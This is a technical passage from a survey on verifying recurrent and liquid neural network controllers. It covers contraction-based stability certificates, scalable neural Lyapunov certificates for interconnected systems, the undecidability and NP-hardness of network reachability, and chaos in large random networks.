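The restriction to constant inputs matters. Gokhale and colleagues give a two-neuron network whose only weights are 4 in one direction and −4 in the other. The symmetric part of the weight matrix is zero, so the network settles for every constant input. The eigenvalues of its Jacobian have real part −1 at every state, which looks like strong damping. But suppose a changing input saturates one neuron while the other stays near zero, and the two swap roles after each time unit. A short calculation with the two Jacobians shows that a small difference between two runs with this same input grows by a factor of about 1.9 every two time units.

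Kozachkov, Ennis and Slotine (2021), in *RNNs of RNNs*, point out that several machine-learning papers treated eigenvalues with negative real parts as proof of stability, although they don't guarantee it in general. They also prove that a condition like Matsuoka's implies contraction if the slopes change slowly enough.

Contraction is useful because input from a camera or sensor is never constant. With $g = 0.25$ in the family above, the row-sum test gives a contraction rate of 0.5. The distance $r$ between two runs whose inputs differ by at most 0.01 then obeys $dr/dt \le -0.5r + 0.01$. Whatever their starting states, the runs end up within 0.02 of each other and stay there. This property, called incremental input-to-state stability, guarantees robustness over an unlimited time horizon.

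### Joining modules together

Large systems are easier to certify if engineers can prove a property of each module once and then connect the modules. Proving that each module is stable is not enough, because stable modules can form an unstable system when connected. In the pair $dx/dt = -x + 2y$ and $dy/dt = -y + 2x$, each variable settles if the other is held constant, but when both vary, any nonzero sum $x + y$ grows without limit.

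Small-gain reasoning gives a condition that does work. Let two modules contract at rates $c_1$ and $c_2$, and let $k_{12}$ and $k_{21}$ bound how strongly a difference in one module disturbs the other. The distances $r_1$ and $r_2$ between two runs then obey

$$\frac{dr_1}{dt} \le -c_1r_1 + k_{12}r_2, \qquad \frac{dr_2}{dt} \le -c_2r_2 + k_{21}r_1$$

Both distances shrink to zero if $k_{12}k_{21} < c_1c_2$. In the failing pair, the left side is 4 and the right side is 1. If module 1 influences module 2 and receives nothing back, the left side is zero, so a one-way chain of contracting modules always contracts. *Perspectives on Contractivity in Control, Optimization, and Learning* (2024) gives the condition for any number of modules, which is that a matrix of these rates and gains must be stable. The engineer only needs to know each module's rate and its sensitivity to the others.

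Small-gain conditions limit the strength of the connections. Kozachkov and colleagues instead require negative feedback, which allows connections of any strength. In the simplest case, if module 2 acts on module 1 through a matrix $L$, then module 1 acts on module 2 through $-L^T$. The connections affect the squared distance between two runs only through the terms $\delta_1^TL\delta_2$ and $-\delta_2^TL^T\delta_1$, which cancel, so the modules keep contracting. This cancellation requires the connections between modules to be linear. Gokhale's network, with weights 4 and −4, is also a negative-feedback loop, but its signals pass through tanh functions whose slopes can differ, so the two terms no longer cancel.

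To test the idea, Kozachkov and colleagues built image classifiers that read a picture one pixel at a time. They generated modules at random, kept those that passed a contraction test on the sizes of their weights, and trained only the connections between modules. Their best network had 16 modules of 32 neurons each, and each module used 3.3 per cent of its possible internal weights. It reached 96.94 per cent accuracy on handwritten digits with the pixels in a scrambled order and 65.72 per cent on small colour photographs. The best earlier recurrent network with a stability guarantee had reached 96.3 and 64.2 per cent. An LSTM, a standard recurrent network with no such guarantee, had reached 92.7 and 59.7 per cent.

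When Kozachkov and colleagues removed the constraint on the connections from a network of 24 modules, accuracy on the digits dropped from 96.7 to 47.0 per cent, so the constraint helped training in this design. Stability guarantees may still reduce accuracy in other designs. S4, a sequence model that they list without a stability guarantee, scored 91.13 per cent on the photographs. However, it had 7.9 million parameters against their network's 130,000, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference in accuracy is due to the constraint.

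A controller also has to work with a machine that may be unstable by itself. Gokhale and colleagues prove that a controller and an observer, which is software that estimates the machine's state from its sensors, can together bring the machine to its one resting state at an exponential rate. The observer must be contracting, and the controller must make the machine contract when given its full state, but the loop as a whole may not contract. The theorem also requires the machine's equations and the exact relation between its state and its sensor readings, which is hard to specify for a camera.

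### Certificates that carry over to larger systems

The strongest claims about size come from work on vehicles, drones and power equipment. *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) considers a group of agents that each react to their neighbours. The goal is string stability, which means that a disturbance does not grow as it passes along the group. In a line of cars, for example, one driver's light braking should not cause a traffic jam further back.

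They train a small neural network $V_i$ for each agent to act as a Lyapunov function, measuring how far that agent is from its target state. A verifier then checks that from one time step to the next

$$V_i(\text{next}) \le \sum_j \gamma_{ij}V_j + \psi|d_i|, \qquad \sum_j\gamma_{ij} \le 1-\varepsilon$$

Here $d_i$ is the disturbance to agent $i$, and the sums run over the agent and its neighbours. After each step, the largest $V_i$ is at most $1-\varepsilon$ times the previous largest, plus what the disturbances add. This bound does not depend on the number of agents.

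Checking takes longer with more agents, so Zhou and colleagues use one certificate for any agents that have the same equations and equivalent places in the wiring. With this reuse, training and verification took about 18 minutes each for a line of 50 vehicles and a small power grid with 50 inverters, and about 20 minutes for 20 drones. Without it, all three runs exceeded a four-hour limit. In simulation, the original vehicle controller amplified a large, slow speed disturbance by a factor of up to 4.6 from one vehicle to the next, while the certified controller kept the factor at 0.993.

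The 2025 paper also gives a theorem for transferring certificates from a verified system to a new one. As printed, it matches each agent in the new system to a different agent in the verified one, so the new system cannot have more agents. *Neural Vector Lyapunov-Razumikhin Certificates for Delayed Interconnected Systems* (Zhou, Wang and Yang, 2026) removes this limit and allows for communication delays. Many agents in a large system may now correspond to the same agent in a small one. Each must have the same equations, arrangement of neighbours and delays as its counterpart, and the certificates must agree wherever neighbourhoods overlap.

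With delays of at most one step, verification took 385 seconds for 10 vehicles and 377 seconds for 50. For power grids, it took 1,998 seconds with 6 inverters and 1,999 seconds with 50. Without reusing certificates, verification took 4,753 seconds for 10 vehicles and exceeded a five-hour limit for 50.

Verification time does not increase because the extra vehicles are copies, so there is nothing new to check. A trained neural network rarely grows by adding copies. Its neurons have different weights, so a liquid network of 38 neurons is not two copies of one with 19, and few of its neurons would count as equivalent. The guarantees also assume discrete time steps, a bounded operating region, and a known limit on how sharply the true dynamics can change.

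The 2025 paper by Zhou and colleagues has another theorem, which does not need copies but again requires one-way wiring. If an engineer attaches new agents to a verified system and the old agents receive nothing from them, the old certificates remain valid and only the new agents need checking. When five vehicles were added to an existing five, this cut verification time from 236 seconds to 61.

### What a contracting network cannot do

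If a network contracts everywhere, runs from different starting states converge when given the same input. With a constant input, such a network cannot have two resting points or oscillate by itself, because runs started at different resting points, or at different points of the same cycle, would never converge. Neither network A, which produces a rhythm, nor network B, which stores a sign, can therefore contract everywhere.

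How much this matters depends on the task. A lane-keeping controller should probably forget a bad camera frame as soon as it can. But if it has to remember for ten seconds that it has passed a road sign, and its contraction rate is 0.5 per second, less than one per cent of the sign's effect remains at the end. A slower rate preserves the memory longer but weakens the robustness bound by the same factor. The digit classifiers of Kozachkov and colleagues had to keep information over hundreds of pixels, so a contracting network can have a useful memory if it fades slowly.

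One reply is to require contraction only in some modules. Davydov and colleagues give a biological example in which a central pattern generator, a circuit that produces the rhythm for walking or swimming, drives a contracting network. The driven network follows the rhythm and settles into a single cycle, whatever state it started in. Similarly, an engineer could put the memory into a two-neuron module like network B and let it drive a contracting network of a hundred neurons. The hard analysis would then cover two state variables instead of 102.

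This works as long as the signals go one way. If the contracting neurons feed back into the memory, the small-gain theorem no longer applies, because it requires every module to contract. A designer who wants the feedback has to analyse the whole loop.

*A sufficient condition for $k$-contraction of the series connection of two systems* (2021) deals with a property weaker than contraction, under which $k$-dimensional volumes shrink but distances need not. When $k = 2$, areas shrink, and a network with bounded states and constant inputs still settles and cannot sustain oscillations. It may have several resting points, so it can hold several memories. Symmetric networks can do the same, but the weights between each pair of neurons must be equal in both directions.

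### Contraction in liquid networks

The theorems so far concern networks with fixed time constants, apart from the excitatory special case. The closest published result for liquid networks seems to be Marino and colleagues' contraction theorem for teams of robots. It covers changes in the communication links as well as in the inputs, so two runs whose links differ slightly should stay close together. This is useful for robots that move in and out of range. However, the printed proof subtracts the network's largest leak, where the matrix measure requires the smallest. A network could therefore meet the stated condition and still fail to contract because of one weakly damped state, so the bound needs correcting before anyone relies on it.

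A cautious row-sum test for ordinary liquid networks is easy to derive. Use the form in the designers' library code, where the synapse from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$ adds $w_{ij}\,\sigma(\cdot)\,(A_{ij} - x_i)$ to the rate of change. Let $s$ be the steepest slope of any synapse's sigmoid, and let $R_i$ be the width of the interval that confines neuron $i$. The value $A_{ij}$ and the state $x_i$ both lie in that interval, so a change in $x_j$ affects neuron $i$ at a rate of at most $w_{ij}sR_i$. Active synapses also strengthen the leak, which can only help. Adding up the row shows that the network contracts if every neuron satisfies

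$$\tau_i\,s\,R_i\sum_j w_{ij} < 1$$

The bound on the state gives the width $R_i$. The inequality holds for any sensory input because input synapses add to the leak, not to the coupling between neurons. Like the earlier row-sum test, it can be checked one neuron's equation at a time.

The oscillating liquid network from the discussion of single neurons has time constants of 1, slopes of at most 0.5 and two synapses of weight 0.4 onto each neuron. The interval for $x$ has width 20, so the left side is 8 and the network correctly fails the test. If all four weights were below 0.05, the network would pass and could no longer oscillate by itself. For weights between 0.05 and 0.4, the test is inconclusive.

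## How hard verification is in the worst case

The row-sum test certifies some networks and gives no answer for others. An ideal method would take a network's equations, a set of starting states and a set of bad states, and always report whether any starting state leads to a bad one. Complexity theorists have worked out how hard this problem is for several kinds of network. They assume every weight is given, so their results apply to networks that are fully known.

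### What the complexity classes mean

A decision problem is a yes-or-no question with infinitely many instances. "Can this network reach that region?" is a decision problem, and each pair of a network and a region is an instance of it. A decision problem is decidable if a single program halts with the right answer on every instance, however long it takes.

Alan Turing showed in 1936 that some problems are undecidable. The best known is the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program ever stops. If a program H could always do this correctly, someone could write a program that runs H on its own code and then does the opposite of what H predicts, so H would be wrong about that program. Running a program that stops will eventually show that it stops, but running a program can never show that it will go on forever. Similarly, simulation alone can show that a network reaches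 a bad state, but not that it never will.

Decidable problems differ in how long they take to solve. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a certificate that a computer can check quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the instance. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, give the example of Sudoku, which can be painstaking to solve but takes seconds to check. An NP-complete problem is one of the hardest in NP, because every other problem in NP translates quickly into it. An example in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) is finding a large group of Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A fast method for one NP-complete problem would give a fast method for all of them. Most computer scientists expect that no such method exists, but this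 question, known as P versus NP, was still open in early December 2026.

In co-NP, "no" answers have short certificates. Safety is naturally this kind of question, because one bad trajectory refutes it but a proof has to cover every starting point. NEXP is like NP, except that the certificate and the time needed to check it may be exponentially long. The hardest problems in NEXP, called NEXP-complete, are known to have no fast method, whether or not P equals NP.

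### A computer made of four numbers

Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, study what happens when a computer applies one fixed network over and over:

$$x_{k+1} = N(x_k)$$

The state $x_k$ consists of four numbers between 0 and 1. $N$ is a ReLU network of width 4, so each layer has at most four neurons, though there may be many layers. For every Turing machine, there is provably a network of this kind that simulates it exactly. A Turing machine consists of a finite table of rules and an unlimited tape of symbols. At each step it reads one cell of the tape, writes a symbol there, moves one cell left or right, and changes its internal state. For every calculation that a computer can carry out, there is a Turing machine that can carry it out too.

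Siegelmann and Sontag solved the problem of storing an unlimited tape in a single number in 1991 by writing the number in base 4 with only the digits 1 and 3. A 0 on the tape becomes the digit 1 and a 1 becomes the digit 3, so the tape 01 is 0.13 in base 4, or 1/4 + 3/16 = 7/16. Binary does not work because 0.0111... and 0.1000... both equal one half, so two different tapes would get the same number. Reading the first binary digit also requires a sudden jump at one half, which a ReLU network cannot make because its output is continuous.

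A number whose first digit is 1 now lies between 1/4 and 1/2, and one whose first digit is 3 lies between 3/4 and 1. No valid tape falls in the gap, so the network can cross it with a sloping line:

$$\text{lead}(x) = 1 + 8\,\text{ReLU}\big(x - \tfrac12\big) - 8\,\text{ReLU}\big(x - \tfrac34\big), \qquad \text{shift}(x) = 4x - \text{lead}(x)$$

For $x$ = 7/16, which is 0.13 in base 4, the first function gives the digit 1 and the second gives 3/4. In base 4, 3/4 is 0.3, the tape with its first symbol removed. To put a digit $a$ on the front of a tape, the network computes $(x+a)/4$. The first coordinate holds the tape to the left of the machine's head, the second holds the machine's internal state and the rest of the tape, and the third is scratch space. To move the head, the network moves a digit from one of the first two coordinates to the other.

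Some Turing machines are universal, meaning they can run any program written on their tape. A single network that simulates one can carry out any computation with fixed, known weights, because the program is part of the network's starting state.

The fourth coordinate deals with invalid starting points. A verification problem normally allows every starting point in some box, but almost none of them are valid encodings. The simulation theorem does not cover the invalid ones, so a trajectory starting at one might reach the target region for reasons unrelated to the machine. The network cannot first convert its inputs to valid encodings, because gaps separate the valid encodings from one another and a continuous function would have to send the whole box to just one of them.

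The fourth coordinate is a flag. Before each step, the network computes an error that is zero when the digits it is about to read are 1 or 3 and positive otherwise. The flag then becomes the larger of its old value and this error, so it can never fall. If the first coordinate starts at 1/3, which is 0.111... in base 4, and the other coordinates are also valid, the flag stays at zero. If the first coordinate starts at 1/8, or 0.02 in base 4, its first digit is 0, so the error is 1/2 and the flag stays at 1/2 or higher. The target region requires a flag of zero, so this start can never reach it.

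### The ladder

The network can reach the target from the starting box exactly when the machine accepts some tape. Questions about the network are therefore at least as hard as the matching questions about Turing machines, and their difficulty depends on how they limit the number of steps.

| Limit on the number of steps | Reachability at width 4 |
|---|---|
| A number in unary | NP-complete |
| A number in binary | NEXP-complete |
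| None | Undecidable |

Writing a million takes a million marks in unary but only twenty digits in binary. Complexity theorists measure running time against the length of the input, so a time limit written in unary can be no larger than that length, while one written in binary can be exponentially larger. In the NP-complete case, the certificate is a starting state, which a computer checks by simulating the network. Bournez and colleagues show that if any starting state reaches the target, one with a reasonably short description does.

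Verification can be undecidable even for a single starting state. The weights, the start and the target are all known, and anyone can calculate each later state exactly, but no general method can determine whether the trajectory ever reaches the target.

All four coordinates stay between 0 and 1, a bound like the one on a liquid neuron's state, but this does not make reachability easier. Narrowing the network is known to help only at width 1, where verification takes polynomial time. Verification is NP-complete at width 3, and width 2 is an open problem. The same is true of estimating the network's lowest output to within any fixed error below 1/4. For these networks, difficulty grows with the number of steps, and four state variables are enough for the worst case.

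### From steps to differential equations

Bournez and colleagues extend these results to neural ODEs with five state variables, though only in discretised form. They first replace each ReLU with a leaky ReLU, which passes on a small fraction of a negative input instead of setting it to zero. This requires a fifth neuron. They then treat each layer as one step of a splitting method, a solver that alternates between two simpler equations, one for the layer's weights and one for its activation function. The step size is 1, and the right-hand side of the differential equation changes from one unit of time to the next. They prove that reachability for the sequence of states this solver computes is NP-complete, NEXP-complete or undecidable, depending on the time limit.

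The printed proof has a gap. It relies on a lemma that requires every layer to be invertible, but the simulating network merges states: flags of 0 and 0.1 both become 1/2 after an error of 1/2. A simpler solver gives the result directly. Take the equation

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -x + N(x)$$

This equation has a leak and a drive, like the leaky integrator with a time constant of 1. The explicit Euler method adds the step size times the rate of change to the current state, so a step of 1 gives $x + (N(x) - x) = N(x)$. The discretised equation therefore runs the Turing machine exactly, with only four variables and a rule that doesn't change over time.

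The exact flow blurs digits that the solver keeps apart, because a leaky neuron covers only 63 per cent of the distance to a fixed drive in one unit of time. Bournez and colleagues point out that their discretised sequence does not in general match the continuous flow either. It is an open problem whether the exact flow of such a jump-free, piecewise affine equation can simulate a Turing machine in any number of dimensions.

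A deployed network is always discretised, so the solver's version is the one that matters. But these theorems assume a step as long as the time constant, which is very coarse, and they do not cover a solver that follows the true solution closely.

### Older results

Siegelmann and Sontag's networks of the early 1990s could already simulate any Turing machine. *A Survey on Analog Models of Computation* (2018) notes that recurrent networks with integer weights are essentially equivalent to finite automata, which have a fixed amount of memory, while rational weights are enough to simulate Turing machines. *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021) adds that the simulation needs arbitrary precision and unlimited computing time, unlike networks as people use them in practice. When the input is in the starting state, Siegelmann and Sontag's construction also works only if that state is encoded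 exactly. The flag removes this restriction, so the newer result applies to the boxes that real verifiers handle.

In 1995 Asarin, Maler and Pnueli proved that reachability for a class of continuous-time systems is decidable in two dimensions but undecidable in three or more. These systems divide space into polyhedral regions, and the state moves at a constant velocity within each one. The velocity jumps at the boundaries between regions, which does not happen in a CT-RNN or a liquid network.

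Katz and co-authors argued in 2017 that verifying ordinary feedforward ReLU networks is NP-complete. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022), Sälzer and Lange found and repaired gaps in both halves of the proof. The hardness half turns a logical formula into a network. For example, $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2 - x_3)$ computes "or", since it is 1 if at least one of the three inputs is 1 and 0 if all three are 0. The network has one such unit for each clause of the formula, and further units force the inputs to be 0 or 1. The clause units can then all output 1 exactly when the formula can be true.

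The other half shows that the problem is in NP, and it also explains why verification takes so long. Each ReLU is either on or off. Once we fix which ones are on, the whole network is linear, and linear programming finds the answer quickly. But 20 neurons have about a million on-off patterns, and 300 have about $2\times10^{90}$. A recurrent network has more patterns because its neurons can switch at every step, so 20 neurons over 15 steps have as many as 300 neurons do in a single pass. Sälzer and Lange prove that the problem remains NP-complete for networks with one hidden layer and one output. If the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit, however, the time needed is polynomial in everything else.

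### No closed-form solution does not mean undecidable

*GoTube* (Gruenbacher, Lechner and colleagues, 2022), a paper on verifying continuous-time networks, states that it is "impossible, that is, undecidable, to exactly predict their behavior" because the equations have no closed-form solution. This is a common mistake. A closed-form solution is a formula for the trajectory in familiar functions, while a question is undecidable if no program can answer it in every case. The lack of a closed-form solution neither implies undecidability nor follows from it.

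The sign of $x + y$ at the start is enough to predict where Network B, the two-neuron network with symmetric weights, ends up, so the formula is unnecessary. In other systems, even a very simple formula is not enough. Every piece of a trajectory is a straight line in the systems that Asarin, Maler and Pnueli studied, but reachability in three dimensions is still undecidable.

Gruenbacher and colleagues compute individual solutions numerically. For equations as smooth as those of liquid networks, a computer can in principle compute a solution to any accuracy over any finite time span. A verifier can therefore, given enough computing time, distinguish a network that reaches a bad state from one that stays at least a millimetre away from it throughout.

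### Checking a Lyapunov function

Over an unlimited horizon, a verifier can check two conditions on a Lyapunov function $V$ instead of following trajectories. $V$ must be zero at the resting point and positive everywhere else, and it must decrease along every trajectory. In many recent methods, $V$ is itself a ReLU network. Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026) prove in *Hyperlyve* that checking either condition is co-NP-complete.

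The two conditions are hard to check for different reasons. A ReLU network divides the state space into polyhedral regions, and $V$ is affine within each region, so its lowest value there is at a corner. Checking that $V$ is positive is quick once the corners are known, but finding them is hard because there can be exponentially many regions.

Checking that $V$ falls can be hard even within a single region. $V$ has a constant slope there, so its rate of change is a fixed combination of the terms in the system's equations. If those terms are quadratic, deciding whether the combination reaches zero anywhere in the region is NP-complete. If the equations are piecewise affine, the check is much easier and takes only one linear program per region. Yarbrough and colleagues note that convex and concave dynamics are also manageable.

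A co-NP-complete problem is still decidable, which makes it far more tractable than an undecidable one. Given a proposed Lyapunov function, a finite calculation can check a claim about a system's behavior over all future time. But no general method finds a suitable function for every nonlinear system.

### What the theorems rule out

These results rule out a general method. Because the problem is undecidable when the horizon is unlimited, every sound verifier must give up or run forever on some safe network. Similarly, for any fixed logical system, some safe networks have no proof of safety. If every safe network had one, a program could search through all possible proofs while simulating the network, and it would eventually find either a proof or a safety violation, which would make the problem decidable.

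None of this shows that a particular trained network lacks a proof. A single network with one starting set and one set of bad states is one instance of the problem and may well be easy. For example, a network that passes the row-sum test has a proof that takes a few additions. The hard instances are networks that theorists built to simulate a computer, and the theorems do not show how often training produces similar networks. Bournez and colleagues acknowledge that their worst-case analysis does not by itself explain how verifiers perform on trained networks.

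The construction needs exact arithmetic. Each time the network takes a digit off the tape, it multiplies the number, and any error in it, by 4. After nine such steps in a row, an error of one in a million grows to more than 1/4, the width of the gap between the two readings. An ordinary 64-bit number has 53 significant binary digits, enough for about 26 cells of tape. Four of these numbers have at most $2^{256}$ combinations, so a simulation on a real computer must eventually repeat itself. This makes the unlimited question decidable in principle, but not in practice, because $2^{256}$ is about $10^{77}$.

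Verification can still be hard when small errors are tolerated. In the robust version of the problem, the answer must be "yes" if some start ends within a distance $\delta$ of the target and "no" if every start ends more than $2\delta$ away, and either answer is acceptable in between. This version also lets theorists study tanh and sigmoid networks, for which exact questions involve exponentials and depend on unproved conjectures. Bournez and colleagues prove that robust verification is NP-complete at width 6 for all the common smooth activation functions, either for a single pass through the network or with a unary limit on the number of steps. Four of the six neurons carry the state and two imitate a ReLU. With a binary limit the question is open, because their method would need a doubly exponential number of digits. The tolerance applies only to the target, and the steps are still exact.

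Restricting the dynamics helps more, because the simulation depends on stretching small differences until they are large enough to read, and a contracting network shrinks them. Bournez and colleagues believe that reachability with a time limit is no longer NEXP-complete if no step can increase distances, but they do not prove it.

For a network that strictly contracts, a short calculation can show that checking a finite period is enough to prove safety for all time. In the two-neuron family from the discussion of contraction, with $g = 0.25$ and no input, each neuron that starts within 0.5 of zero stays in that range, and the distance to the resting point shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-0.5t}$. After 7.9 units of time, every trajectory that started in that range is within 0.01 of the resting point. If all the bad states are further away than that, a verifier only has to check the first 7.9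 units.

The remaining check can still be hard when there are many neurons. Multiplying a network's outputs by a small enough constant makes the network contracting, and shrinking the target by the same factor leaves the answer for a single step unchanged. Contraction can therefore remove the undecidability, but checking a single step is still NP-complete in the worst case.

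## Chaos and sensitivity in large networks

Theorists designed the Turing-machine networks to amplify small differences, but a large network with random weights also amplifies them if its connections are strong enough, even when each neuron is a plain leaky integrator.

### What a positive exponent costs

Start two copies of a network a tiny distance $\varepsilon$ apart and give them the same input. While the copies stay close, the distance between them grows roughly as

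$$d(t) \approx \varepsilon\,e^{\lambda t}$$

where $\lambda$ is the largest Lyapunov exponent, the average exponential rate at which nearby trajectories separate. A network with bounded states is chaotic if $\lambda$ is positive. The error reaches a size $\Delta$ after a time

$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\varepsilon}$$

With $\lambda = 1$, an error of one millionth reaches size 1 after 13.8 time units. Measuring the starting state to one more decimal digit adds only 2.3 units, because $\ln 10$ is about 2.3. An ordinary 64-bit floating-point number holds about 16 digits, so an error in the last digit reaches size 1 after roughly 37 units. If the time unit is a neuron's time constant of 10 milliseconds, 37 units is 0.37 seconds.

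A network of $N$ neurons has $N$ Lyapunov exponents. *Lyapunov spectrum of random neural networks* (Clark, 2026) explains them with a tiny ball of starting states, which the dynamics deform into an ellipsoid. Each axis of the ellipsoid grows or shrinks at a rate given by one exponent. In a contracting network, every exponent is negative. The largest exponent of network A, the two-neuron oscillator, is zero, because a copy of the network that starts slightly ahead on the cycle stays slightly ahead. By the Poincaré–Bendixson theorem, a network with constant inputs needs at least three neurons to be chaotic.

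### Chaos from random wiring

Sompolinsky, Crisanti and Sommers (1988), in *Chaos in random neural networks*, studied a network of identical neurons:

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = -x_i + \sum_{j=1}^{N} J_{ij}\tanh x_j$$

The weights $J_{ij}$ are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance $g^2/N$. Dividing the variance by $N$ keeps the total input to a neuron about the same size as the network grows, so $g$ alone sets the strength of the coupling. In the limit of large $N$, all activity dies out if $g$ is below 1, and the network is chaotic if $g$ is above 1.

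The threshold is $g = 1$ because $\tanh x$ is nearly $x$ near zero, which makes the Jacobian there $-I + J$. By the circular law, the eigenvalues of a large random matrix like $J$ fill a disc of radius $g$ evenly. The leak term $-I$ moves the disc one unit to the left, so the largest real part is $g - 1$. Small disturbances of the silent state therefore die away when $g < 1$, but when $g > 1$ many of them grow at once and the tanh functions mix them together.

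An unstable resting point doesn't prove chaos, as network A shows, so the 1988 theory needs a second step. Each neuron receives a sum of many small, nearly unrelated signals, which behaves like random noise. The noise must have the same statistics as the activity that produces it, and above $g = 1$ the only stable solution to this condition is chaotic. (*Statistical field theory for neural networks* (2019) gives the full derivation, which the original paper only summarises.)

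*Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks* (Engelken, Wolf and Abbott, 2020) shows the two regimes in simulations of 1,000 neurons. At $g = 0.99$ the activity dies out, and at $g = 1.2$ it keeps fluctuating irregularly. The neuron equations have the same terms in both networks, but the typical weight is 0.031 in the first and 0.038 in the second.

One could still estimate $g$ from the sizes of a single neuron's incoming weights, but that estimate would not show whether the network is chaotic. If a designer makes the random weights symmetric, so that $J_{ij} = J_{ji}$, the weights into any one neuron are still 1,000 independent random numbers with the same variance, but the network now has Hopfield's energy function and always settles, however large $g$ is. The difference appears only when one compares the weights of different neurons. *Efficient coding with chaotic neural networks*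 (2024) accordingly attributes the chaos to the disorder of the connections.

The form of the neuron's equation affects how chaos begins. The onset is gradual with tanh, which is steepest at zero. *Discontinuous transition to chaos in a canonical random neural network* (2024) shows that the onset is abrupt if the slope at zero is a local minimum. *Transition to chaos in random neuronal networks* (2015) finds that large networks are chaotic at every gain if the nonlinearity is sharp enough. The distribution of the weights also matters. *Slow Transition to Low-Dimensional Chaos in Heavy-Tailed Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) finds that when a few connections are far stronger than the rest, the transition is slower and the chaos has fewer dimensions.

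Wainrib and Touboul (2012), in *Topological and Dynamical Complexity of Random Neural Networks*, argue that the network contracts everywhere when $g$ is below 1. They infer this from the signs of the Jacobian's eigenvalues, but the example by Gokhale and colleagues showed that these signs don't guarantee contraction. In Euclidean distance, contraction fails above about $g = 0.71$, where some small disturbances grow before they die away.

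The threshold is also sharp only for very large networks. Wainrib and Touboul estimate that the transition is spread over a range of about $1/\sqrt N$ in $g$, which is 0.01 for 10,000 neurons and 0.23 for 19. We can therefore infer little from the theory about the 19-neuron driving controller, whose wiring isn't random anyway.

### What grows with the network

Below the threshold, the silent state is the only equilibrium. Just above it, Wainrib and Touboul find that the average number of equilibria grows as

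$$e^{N(g-1)^2}$$

apart from factors that grow more slowly. With $g = 1.1$ and 1,000 neurons, this is about 22,000, and doubling the number of neurons squares it, to nearly 500 million. Most of the equilibria are saddles, which attract the state from some directions and repel it in others. Wainrib and Touboul suggest that this causes the chaos, since a trajectory that wanders among so many saddles is easily deflected. In support, they point out that the growth rate $(g-1)^2$ equals the Lyapunov exponent near the threshold. (Their exponent is for the squared distance, so it is twice the usual one.)

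For a verifier, this means a list of resting points, or equilibria, would be enormous and of little use. Yang, La Camera and Mongillo (2025), in *On the relationship between equilibria and dynamics in large, random neuronal networks*, study a related network of ReLU neurons with mostly inhibitory connections. In the chaotic regime it has exponentially many equilibria, none of them stable. Each repels the state in only a few directions. At one setting, less than 4 per cent of the eigenvalues have positive real parts. The equilibria do help locate the activity, because they lie close together in a small region that also contains the chaotic trajectories.

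Engelken and colleagues computed all the Lyapunov exponents of the 1988 network. They followed a set of small disturbances along a trajectory and regularly reset them to be perpendicular and of equal length, so that they did not all line up with the fastest-growing direction. As $N$ grows, the largest exponent soon levels off, so the prediction horizon doesn't keep shrinking. But the number of positive exponents grows in proportion to $N$. A network twice as large has twice as many independent directions in which errors grow, and it loses information about its starting state twice as fast.

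Even when the network is chaotic, its trajectory ends up on a set with far fewer dimensions than the state space. One can estimate the set's dimension from the exponents by finding the dimension at which volumes neither grow nor shrink on average. For the tanh network, this estimate stays below 10 per cent of $N$, so a network of 1,000 neurons moves on a set of fewer than 100 dimensions.

Engelken and colleagues also found that the effective number of neurons taking part in the fastest-growing disturbance is about $N/3$ at any moment, and that the subset changes over time. An engineer therefore could not find a single unstable neuron to repair.

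The 1988 paper left a formula for the full set of exponents as an open problem, which Clark solved in October 2026. The AI model GPT-6 Astra produced the first derivation after working alone for 100 minutes, and Clark then found a more transparent one with help from GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The results agree closely with simulations of 4,096 neurons and confirm that the number of unstable directions is proportional to $N$. The derivation assumes that two limits can be exchanged, which still needs rigorous justification. It uses only $g$, the nonlinearity and the solver's time step, so one can predict a good deal about a large random network without knowing its individual weights.

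Engelken and colleagues found that coarser time steps produce more positive exponents, so a coarsely discretised network can be more chaotic than the differential equation it came from.

### Input can stop the chaos

These results are for networks without input, but a controller receives input all the time. Rajan, Abbott and Sompolinsky (2009), in *Stimulus-Dependent Suppression of Chaos in Recurrent Neural Networks*, simulated 1,000 neurons with $g = 1.5$ and a time constant of 10 milliseconds. The neurons received oscillating inputs with the same frequency and strength, but each with its own random phase. At 4 cycles per second, an input of strength 0.04 added a regular rhythm to the chaos. At a strength of 0.2, the chaos disappeared and every neuron followed the rhythm exactly.

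The input strength needed to suppress the chaos depends on the input's frequency. A strength of 0.2 is enough only between about 3 and 7 cycles per second, and 20 cycles per second requires 0.44. An engineer who tested this network with an input of strength 0.2 at 4 cycles per second would see repeatable behaviour, but the network would be chaotic with the same strength at 20. Anyone who claims that a network isn't chaotic therefore has to specify the inputs, as with any other guarantee.

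Whether input can suppress chaos also depends on the fraction of neurons that receive it. Takasu and Aoyagi (2023) show in *Suppression of chaos in a partially driven recurrent neural network* that below a critical fraction, no input, however strong, can suppress the chaos. The critical fraction depends only on how chaotic the network is without input. This limit could apply to the many applications in which only some neurons receive input directly.

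### Gates and liquid time constants

The closest theory to liquid networks comes from Krishnamurthy, Can and Schwab (2020), in *Theory of gating in recurrent neural networks*. They add two gates to each neuron:

$$\frac{dh_i}{dt} = \sigma_z(z_i)\Big[-h_i + \sum_j J_{ij}\tanh(g\,h_j)\,\sigma_r(r_j)\Big]$$

The weights $J_{ij}$ now have variance $1/N$, and $g$ is the gain of the tanh. The gates $\sigma_z$ and $\sigma_r$ take values between 0 and 1 and depend on the network's recent activity. The update gate $\sigma_z$ sets how fast each neuron responds, like a liquid time constant, and the output gate $\sigma_r$ sets how much of its signal reaches the others. If both gates stay half open, the signals are half as strong, so the silent state becomes unstable at $g = 2$ instead of 1.

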